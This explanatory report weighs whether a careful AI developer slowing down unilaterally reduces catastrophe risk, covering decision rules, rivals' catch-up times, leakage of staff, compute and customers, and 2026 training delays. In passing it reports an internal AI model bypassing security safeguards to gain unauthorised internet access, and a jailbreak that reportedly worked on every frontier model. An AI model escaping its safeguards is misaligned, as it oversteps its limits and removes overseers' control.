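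Suppose that, in the worked example, both developers eventually build dangerous AI, each could cause a catastrophe independently, and neither can protect the world from the other. If the careful developer keeps pace, the world avoids catastrophe only if both systems turn out to be safe. The chance of that is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%, so the total risk is 44%. If the careful developer slows down, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%, and the risk falls to 40.5%. The order in which they arrive makes no difference. Slowing down is better here even though r is 30%, the value at which it was worse in the original example.

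A careful developer's lead would probably protect others from some dangers but not all. A developer that builds advanced AI first might use it to find and fix security flaws before a rival's system can exploit them, but it might have no way to stop the rival from losing control of its own AI. Anyone who argues for keeping the lead therefore has to explain how the leader would use it to protect everyone else.

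### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Reasonable people could disagree about every number in the example by a factor of two or more. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when someone can list the possible situations but has no basis for assigning probabilities to them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes two rules for such cases. Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin or maxmin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker works out how far each option would fall short of the best choice in each situation, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

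In two hypothetical situations, the chances of the rival arriving first are the same as before, 20% and 50%. In situation A, the rival is careless. The careful developer's risk is 20% at full speed and 15% if it slows down, while the rival's is 60%. In situation B, speed itself is the danger. The careful developer's risk is 60% at full speed and 30% if it slows down, and the rival's is again 60%.

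| Choice | Total risk in A | Total risk in B | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pace | 28% | 60% | 60% | 15 points |
| Slow down | 37.5% | 45% | 45% | 9.5 points |

Under both rules, the developer should keep pace if it considers only situation A, but slow down if it also considers B. Dominitz and Manski make the general point that a decision-maker's choice can change markedly with the list of situations considered, even when the aims and rule stay the same.

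Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the choice among the others, a known weakness that *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes. Suppose the developer could also sprint, which would guarantee that it arrives first, with a risk of 20% in A and 80% in B. Sprinting has the largest regret of the three options, at 35 points, so the developer would reject it. But sprinting would have been the best choice in A, so adding it raises the largest regret from slowing down to 17.5 points, while the largest regret from keeping pace stays at 15. The developer would now keep pace.

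A developer losing control of its own AI is also a worst case, so anyone preparing for the worst has to consider it unless evidence rules it out. A frightening scenario about a careless rival is therefore not enough to settle whether slowing down alone would raise the risk.

### What evidence must supply

To apply the condition to a real slowdown, someone would need to estimate:

- **The chance that the rival arrives first anyway (q0).** This depends on the size of the current lead and on how fast each side is moving.
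- **The increase in that chance from slowing down (q1 − q0).** This depends on the length of the slowdown compared with the catch-up time, meaning how long the rival would need to reach the capability at which the leader stopped. It also depends on how much talent, compute and custom the leader would lose to its rivals.
- **The careful developer's own risk at full speed (c0).** Outsiders need to be able to check this, because the developer has an interest in a low figure.
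- **The safety gained by slowing down (g).** This depends on what researchers do with the time and how productive their work is.
- **The risk if the rival arrives first (r).** This includes accidents and deliberate misuse, and for a hostile government the misuse may matter more.
- **The rival's response.** A slowdown could change the rival's speed as well as its care, and could prompt governments to act.
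- **The danger that remains after the first arrival.** This depends on whether a leader that controls its AI could protect the world from a rival that does not control its own.

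## How soon would rivals catch up with a leader that slows down?

A careful developer that stops keeps its lead only for as long as its rivals need to catch up. Hardly anyone has observed a follower trying to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so researchers measure the follower's lag, which is easier. The lag is how long ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now. In late 2026 the top American companies were at most a few months apart. The best Chinese and open-weight models were roughly two to eight months behind, depending on the model and the test.

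### Other American companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google was therefore about two and a half months behind the other two companies.

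Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That one release raised the record by more than it usually rises in four months, and a rival's next release could do the same.

Companies outside the top three are also close behind. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Grok was just behind Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only two months before. If one American company stopped for half a year, another American company would probably pass it before any Chinese company did.

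### Chinese and open-weight models

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so measurements of Chinese models and of open-weight models overlap. Epoch AI compared countries on its index, using models released up to December 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete.

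Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on hacking tasks and gives its estimates in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, then looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score.

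| Source and date | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
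| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight), hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grew to 93 days because another month passed without a better open-weight model. Moonshot had launched the model about 12 days before publishing the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so it took less than eight weeks to match Claude Fable 5.1.

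The estimated lag can depend more on the choice of test than on the model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses Artificial Analysis data, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it eight months behind. DeepSeek described the model as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, especially in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, although it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

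Public tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lags are probably a better guide to general ability.

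Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, also did much better on some tests than on others. In July it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and apps, which unsettled Americans who had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved about half the time.

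In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's model dates from June, so anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability about five months later. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while freely available models had become more capable.

A difference in scores is a poor measure of how many months a follower is behind. In April, Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the same month and found it eight months behind. The two measures can differ even on the same index. On Epoch's, Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of eight points but an average lag of only four months, although OpenAI took about eight months to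 gain eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This can happen because the best score rises in jumps. If a leader jumped four months ago from just below a follower's present score to eight points above it, the follower is eight points behind but only four months late.

A rival can also become dangerous without catching up. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A lead of six or seven months in hacking ability did not prevent the public from getting that capability.

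### What public models leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company finished a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese rival released its own at once, a public lag of four months would mean a real lag of seven. If the Chinese company also held its model back for three months, the real lag would be four months. Outsiders rarely know how long either side has waited.

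A slowdown makes the public gap even harder to interpret. If a leader withholds a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026, its lead appears to shrink even though its capabilities have not fallen. A leader that has stopped training can appear to keep its lead for months by releasing models it had already finished. To tell whether a company has lost its lead by slowing down, governments would need information from inside the company, and ideally from inside its rivals.

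### From lag to catch-up time

A follower's lag is measured while both sides are still advancing, so it may not match the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower six months behind might need less than six months, because it has more compute than the leader had at the same stage. It might also need longer, because much of its progress came from methods the leader discovered, and the leader would no longer be discovering new ones.

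Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models both effects. The follower's progress per month is

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γ_B·t) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

The first product is the follower's own research, and the second is diffusion from the leader. The terms are:

- **F_B and F**, the capabilities of the follower and the leader. Zero means AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and one means AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
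- **a_B**, the speed of the follower's own research at the start, measured at capability zero.
- **e^(γ_B·t)**, the growth in the follower's research capacity after t months. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed of research, so this factor doubles every year.
- **φ(F_B)/φ(0)**, the speed-up that the follower gets from using its own AI in research. It rises from 1 to 10 as capability goes from zero to one.
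- **δ**, the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in Gan's calibration.
- **max(F − F_B, 0)**, the gap itself, or zero if the follower has moved ahead and has nothing left to learn from the leader.

Diffusion slows as the follower closes the gap, until only its own research carries it forward. If that research runs at a constant speed a and diffusion adds δ times the remaining gap each month, a follower that trails by G when the leader stops catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. For a follower that had been keeping pace, this is (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times its lag. When u is 3.9, the multiple is two, so a follower six months behind catches up in 12. It covers the first half of the gap in just under four months and the rest in about eight more.

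In the full calibration, a follower six months behind again needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted, but that figure is an input. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project and fitted the follower's research speed and diffusion rate to them. The fit implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up time would require diffusion to supply 94% of progress if the lag were four months, and 58% if it were eight. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would close a six-month lag in six months, or in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader.

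Most of the 2026 lags for Chinese models in the table are between three and eight months. If catching up takes twice as long as the lag, an American pause could last roughly six to 16 months before a Chinese company drew level. With no diffusion, it could last only three to eight months. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than either range. The extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment research would fall in the upper part of the longer range or exceed it.

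A leader that slows down is harder to overtake than one that stops. In Gan's model, a follower can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, that research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. Because speed rises only with the square root of compute, the leader could stay ahead by devoting 0.86% of its compute to capability research, instead of the 50% it uses at full speed. Near that minimum, however, the leader takes about 47 months to finish instead of 18, and the follower draws level just as the leader finishes. If the leader devotes 0.5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

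### Rules that lower the leader's risk and raise the world's

Keeping the lead does not guarantee a safer world. Gan simulates several ways a leading country could slow its own companies while a foreign follower, whose safety research is half as productive, races at full speed. When Gan leaves out the follower, the leader's own AI carries a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. A limit on monthly risk, which slows development whenever the risk would exceed it, cuts that to 65%. A rule that makes researchers use AI models from some months earlier, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, cuts it to 68%. But when Gan includes the follower, the risk limit raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%, and the rule on older models raises it to 87%.

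The middle columns of the table divide the total risk according to whose AI causes the catastrophe, with small differences from rounding.

| What the leader does | Total risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Total if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
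| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Uses 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Limits the monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

Both rules do harm because they slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable and most dangerous. The follower then narrows the gap, and the world spends longer with two highly capable systems in use, one of them less safe. The leader still finishes first under both rules. The simpler break-even condition leaves out this harm because it includes the rival's danger only when the rival wins.

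A pause at the start works much better in the model. The leader's safety research then protects every later AI system, and the follower spends the early months on less dangerous systems. This counts against the plan to race ahead and save the lead for a pause at the last moment. But the best time to pause depends on how fast AI develops. If the leader would need 36 months at full speed instead of 18, its best pause begins almost 15 months in, and the total risk is still 49%.

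Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the growth of compute and the follower's weaker safety research are also assumptions. Gan further assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Without that last assumption, even the 12-month pause with safety research leaves a 94% risk (last column). If the follower also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47%, so a leader that pauses has a strong reason to share what it learns about safety.

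### Distillation

The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, separately accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

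Reuters wrote in November that Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from original work on its architecture, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence that Moonshot can progress without new outputs from American models, but K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and the company could have used answers collected before the defences were strengthened.

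The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. American companies set their public models to refuse many hacking requests, so a model trained on those models' answers would learn less about hacking than about other work. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5, which makes that explanation less convincing, at least for the newer model.

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Lifland and colleagues have good reason to expect Chinese companies to gain less from an American slowdown than it first appears. American officials cannot easily argue both that Chinese progress depends on American models and that China would race ahead without them. In Gan's model, halving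 the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

### Theft of model weights

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported American accusations of intellectual property theft, a phrase that can cover both distillation and stealing a model's weights. Distillation takes time and usually produces an imperfect copy. A rival that stole the weights of the leader's best model would have that model at once, even if the leader had never released it, and would need only enough chips to run it. Gan's equation has no term for such a jump, which would cut the time needed to catch a halted leader from 12 months to however long the theft took.

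Theft also threatens a leader that keeps racing. If its security is weak, each advance gives a thief something better to steal, so the lead it gains by going faster may last only until the next break-in. In the break-even condition, the downside of slowing down depends only on how much it raises the rival's chance of arriving first, and theft raises that chance whether or not the leader slows down. A leader could also use a slowdown to improve its security.

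## What does a developer lose by slowing down, and who gains it?

A developer that slows down falls behind rivals that don't, and it may also lose researchers, compute and customers. Leakage is the part of these losses that moves to rivals and speeds them up. Climate economists use the same word for emissions that shift abroad when one country taxes carbon.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the rival's gain in progress divided by the slowing developer's loss. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a careful developer and its rival would each normally make 12 months of progress in a year. The careful developer runs at half speed for the year and loses six months of progress. The rival gains 0.6 months by hiring some of the careful developer's researchers, 0.9 months by renting chips that the careful developer no longer orders, and 0.3 months by spending new customers' fees on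 research. Its total gain is 1.8 months, so the leakage rate is 1.8 ÷ 6, or 30%.

| At the end of the year | Careful developer keeps pace | Careful developer slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer's progress | 12 months | 6 months |
| Rival's progress | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Combined progress | 24 months | 19.8 months |
| Who leads, and by how much | Careful developer, by 4 months | Rival, by 3.8 months |
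| Best model, counted from the rival's starting point | 16 months | 13.8 months |

If the developer gives up D months of progress and the leakage rate is L, the rival gains DL months. Combined progress falls by D(1 − L), which is 4.2 months here, so the field slows whenever leakage is below 100%. The gap between the two moves in the rival's favour by D(1 + L), or 7.8 months. Six of those months come from the slowdown itself and 1.8 from leakage, so the careful developer would have lost its lead even without leakage.

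The best model in the world is also 2.2 months less advanced than it would have been, even though the rival built it. But if the careful developer halted for the whole year and the leakage rate was 40%, the rival would gain 4.8 months, more than its initial four-month lag. The best model would then be 0.8 months more advanced than if nobody had slowed down, although combined progress would still fall by 7.2 months.

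The leakage rate can even be negative, because followers learn from leaders. If the rival in the example lost two months of progress because it had fewer new methods to copy and weaker models to distil, it would end the year 0.2 months worse off, even after gaining researchers, chips and customers. In Gan's calibration, most of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, so a negative rate is plausible for a follower that is well behind. It is less likely among the top American companies, which are nearly level and have less to learn from one another.

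No one appears to have measured the rate for a real AI slowdown. The evidence concerns the separate channels, and it is uneven.

### Researchers

Researchers who want to work on the most capable models have a reason to leave a company that has stopped building them. So do researchers who are paid partly in shares, if the shares are likely to fall. Those who leave take unpublished methods with them, so a rival that hires them can gain more than their labour. The rival gains less if it has no spare compute for their experiments.

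Other researchers choose an employer because it is careful. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates mention a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. A rival could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

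Hiring data from before the slowdowns favoured Anthropic. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic had also kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic's reputation for care evidently did not drive engineers away. But it was also growing fast and building some of the best models at the time, and the figures do not measure how many people would stay if it stopped doing so.

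Companies also lose staff by moving fast. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His announcement, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), several prominent safety researchers have also broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. People who leave for this reason are unlikely to join a faster company, so their departure slows their old employer without speeding up a rival.

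Such resignations can still hurt safety if they leave a careful company with fewer people who would hold it back. Under SURA, even alignment staff would resign. Scott Alexander thinks this would damage the world's chances if no global pause follows. Mowshowitz replies that quitting while raising the alarm clearly works. Coxon's announcement drew 172 million views on X, which supports the claim that quitting can raise the alarm.

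A company that slows down can keep more of its capability researchers by giving them other work. Irving recommends this, and Anthropic has begun doing it. In the months before December 2026 it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They come mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model learns from rewards) and inference (running finished models). While they stay at Anthropic, rivals get neither their labour nor their unpublished methods. Anthropic announced the larger move only on 30 November, so it is too early to know how many will stay or how productive pretraining specialists will be in safety work.

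### Compute

Developers commit to chips and data centres long before they use them. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A developer that pauses training generally still has to pay for such capacity, and a rival can use it only if the developer sublets it or gives up the contract. A slowdown of a few weeks or months should therefore free up little compute for rivals.

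Over several years the leakage could be much larger. Chipmakers can produce only so many advanced chips, so if a careful company ordered fewer for 2028, others would probably buy the rest. Competitors already sell each other computing capacity. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, has reportedly sold Anthropic a large part of its own. A company that wants to slow down without leaving more chips for its rivals may have to keep ordering chips that it does not intend to use for capability research. That is expensive, and rivals could doubt the company's intentions because it would still be able to speed up again at short notice.

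A developer that slows training could use the freed chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. In the spring of 2026, demand for Claude was high enough that Anthropic tightened its usage limits during weekday peak hours. In Gan's simulation, a pause lowered the risk far more when the leader did safety research than when it used all its compute to serve customers. But serving customers protects the developer's revenue, so the use of compute that best keeps customers from switching to rivals may do the least for safety.

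Some of the compute may also go back into capabilities. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research during the training delay and expects that work to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Recovering that time reduces both what the company loses and how much the delay slows the frontier.

### Customers

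Customers' fees help pay for the next model, and investors pay for the rest because they expect future fees. A developer whose models fall behind may lose both customers and investors, while the rival that wins those customers can spend their fees on research. If Decker is right that companies need a lead and some market power to afford precautions, a developer that lost revenue would also spend less on safety.

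Business customers have moved between AI developers in large numbers before. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27%, down from 50% two years earlier, and Google 21%. These figures are a year old, and the leading companies replace their models every few months, so the shares may have changed since.

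A programmer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code, though the customer then has to retest its software and may need new contracts and security approvals. In a Menlo survey from mid-2025, only 11% of customers had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Most customers thus stayed with a supplier that kept giving them better models. A long pause would remove that reason to stay, so the low switching rate probably understates how many customers a paused developer would lose.

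A delay in training takes months to affect customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, three weeks before announcing that it had delayed pretraining their successor, and kept all its current models on sale. Rojas suggests that a slower release schedule could help OpenAI and Google, because business customers plan around predictable releases. If so, the effect should appear later in 2027, when the delayed model would otherwise have been on sale.

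Cash reserves also make a developer's next model less dependent on current sales. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a record share offering that raised $81 billion (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). A company with that much cash can absorb a few weeks of lost sales without cutting its research, but this would be harder for a company with less cash or one that paused for a year.

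Caution can attract customers as well. Anthropic rejected Pentagon terms that would have allowed any lawful use of Claude. This looked likely to cost it revenue, but seems to have helped the company more than it hurt. The dispute is a weak precedent for a unilateral pause, though people who favour one sometimes cite it. Claude remained just as good for Anthropic's other customers, whereas a pause would eventually leave all of a developer's customers with an inferior product.

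### When developers withheld models

The earliest case, Anthropic's delayed release of Claude, is also the one where slowing down most clearly lost a developer customers. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and it was a household name by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users before the end of 2023.

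Nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have matched ChatGPT's success. If so, Anthropic gave up the largest consumer market in AI when it held Claude back, and delayed the rush to build chatbots by a few months at most. Anthropic still reached the frontier and, on Menlo's figures, overtook OpenAI among business customers three years later. OpenAI gained in 2022 by being first to a market that Anthropic had left open, not by acquiring staff or compute from Anthropic.

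Anthropic withheld a model again in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their software. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic lost sales to everyone else. The restriction was also short, since Anthropic had Mythos and Fable models on the market by June. Training did not stop in either case, so the two cases provide evidence about lost customers but little about lost capability.

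In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. The trigger was a report of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that outside experts said worked on every frontier model. Days earlier, Amodei had asked the government to block dangerous AI.

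Anthropic survived losing its best products for almost three weeks. Five months later it sold shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.1 trillion, so investors evidently did not think that customers had left for good. But the restrictions on OpenAI limited where those customers could go, which made the episode closer to a joint slowdown. A company that withdrew its models alone might lose more customers.

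In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) put the new model level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on Epoch's index and three points behind on Artificial Analysis's. OpenAI had also been level with Anthropic on Epoch's index in early October, so withholding a finished model for a few weeks caused no lasting loss of position on that measure. Early reactions from users were less favourable than the scores, though Mowshowitz thought it too soon to judge.

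### When developers delayed training

Delays in training are closer to the slowdown that the argument is about, and only two are well documented, both from the autumn of 2026. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored well two months later, but OpenAI may have done much of that model's training before the delay, so its scores do not show that OpenAI lost nothing by delaying. The models that the delay affected may not be public yet.

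On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. He said no incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it could do more testing.

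Lotz reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 alone raised the record by five. The delay could therefore erase much of Anthropic's lead and still be hard to detect in public scores, because each new release moves them by more than 1.6 points.

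The size of the lead matters, and some observers think it is very small. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is following the plan to save its lead for alignment work near the end, but will have less than a month of lead to use. If so, a single six-week delay or one badly timed release by a competitor would erase the lead that the strategy relies on.

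After news of the delay, Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher, according to Nolan, and closed up 15.86%, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value. In *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, 정 (2026) relays the view that the safety measures had raised trust in the company. 정 also mentions bargain hunters, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

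Other AI shares also rose that day, Alphabet's by 7.4%, and Reuters had just reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Investors may have expected a six-week delay to do little harm, but the rise cannot show how much of the increase, if any, the delay caused. It also reflects expected profit, which might not fall even if Anthropic lost its technical lead.

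Anthropic gives up even less by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one. The mathematician Olle Häggström calculates the effect in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If AI needs six more generations to move beyond human control, and nothing advances during the waits, they add 84 days in total (6 × 14). He considers both assumptions generous. The waits therefore slow Anthropic only slightly and give everyone else little extra time.

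Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing despite short-term losses, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. Companies also choose when to hold back, and they are more likely to do so when they have little to lose. Every voluntary case since 2023 involved a company with one of the best models in the world, plenty of customers and a new product on sale or nearly ready. These cases suggest that a leader can delay for several weeks without serious harm. They don't show how much it would lose over a year, since losses of staff, chip orders and customers would compound, and they are even weaker evidence about a company that was already behind.

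These cases also don't provide a leakage rate. They show roughly how much time the slowing developer gave up, but nobody has separated a rival's extra progress from the progress it would have made anyway. At a leakage rate of 30%, a six-week delay would speed a rival up by less than two weeks, which no public test could detect.

### Would a public pause persuade others?

Advocates of a unilateral pause argue that it would also reduce the rival's gain by sending a signal that a warning cannot, because the company gives something up when it pauses. Vitalik Buterin says that someone who hears developers warn that AI may soon be able to destroy the world, and then sees them building it at full speed, naturally wonders whether they belong to a death cult. Stopping would make the developers' actions consistent with their warnings.

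In one version of the proposal, Anthropic would pause capability work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause and ask other companies to join. Supporters think this would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their heads, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have both suggested they would stop if others did. They also think Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies could not gain much in three months.

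Events in September 2026 give this idea some support. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed it, Parekh reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also backed it. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against slowing down. The American and Chinese governments both left the matter to the companies. The quick response suggests that the leading companies watch one another closely. But Amodei was asking everyone to slow down together, and his rivals gave up nothing by endorsing that request.

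Anthropic's training delay in November drew quick reactions. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The next day, the European Union's digital ministers called for global collaboration on AI safety, according to the news aggregator Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call for a ban on superintelligent AI.

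None of these responses was a matching delay, and the legislation Amodei proposed in the same essay may have prompted them more than the delay did. Germany's digital minister said that Europe was still catching up with the frontier and that slowing down at Europe's expense was not the best idea. A government whose companies are behind may welcome the leader's delay without wanting its own companies to slow down.

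Sceptics add that if a company announces a pause and nobody follows, it loses time and others will take its next announcement less seriously. Irving's limited pause would lose the company less time, because it would resume training if others carried on. But saying so in advance weakens the pressure on rivals, because any that dislike the pause can wait for it to end.

Irving would let the company define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. The company might stop only its frontier training runs, or also its smaller capabilities experiments, and then refine the definition with other companies and countries over time. It could start such a pause much sooner than a negotiated one. But outsiders would find a pause built around one company's internal structure harder to check, and a rival that cannot check it has less reason to join.

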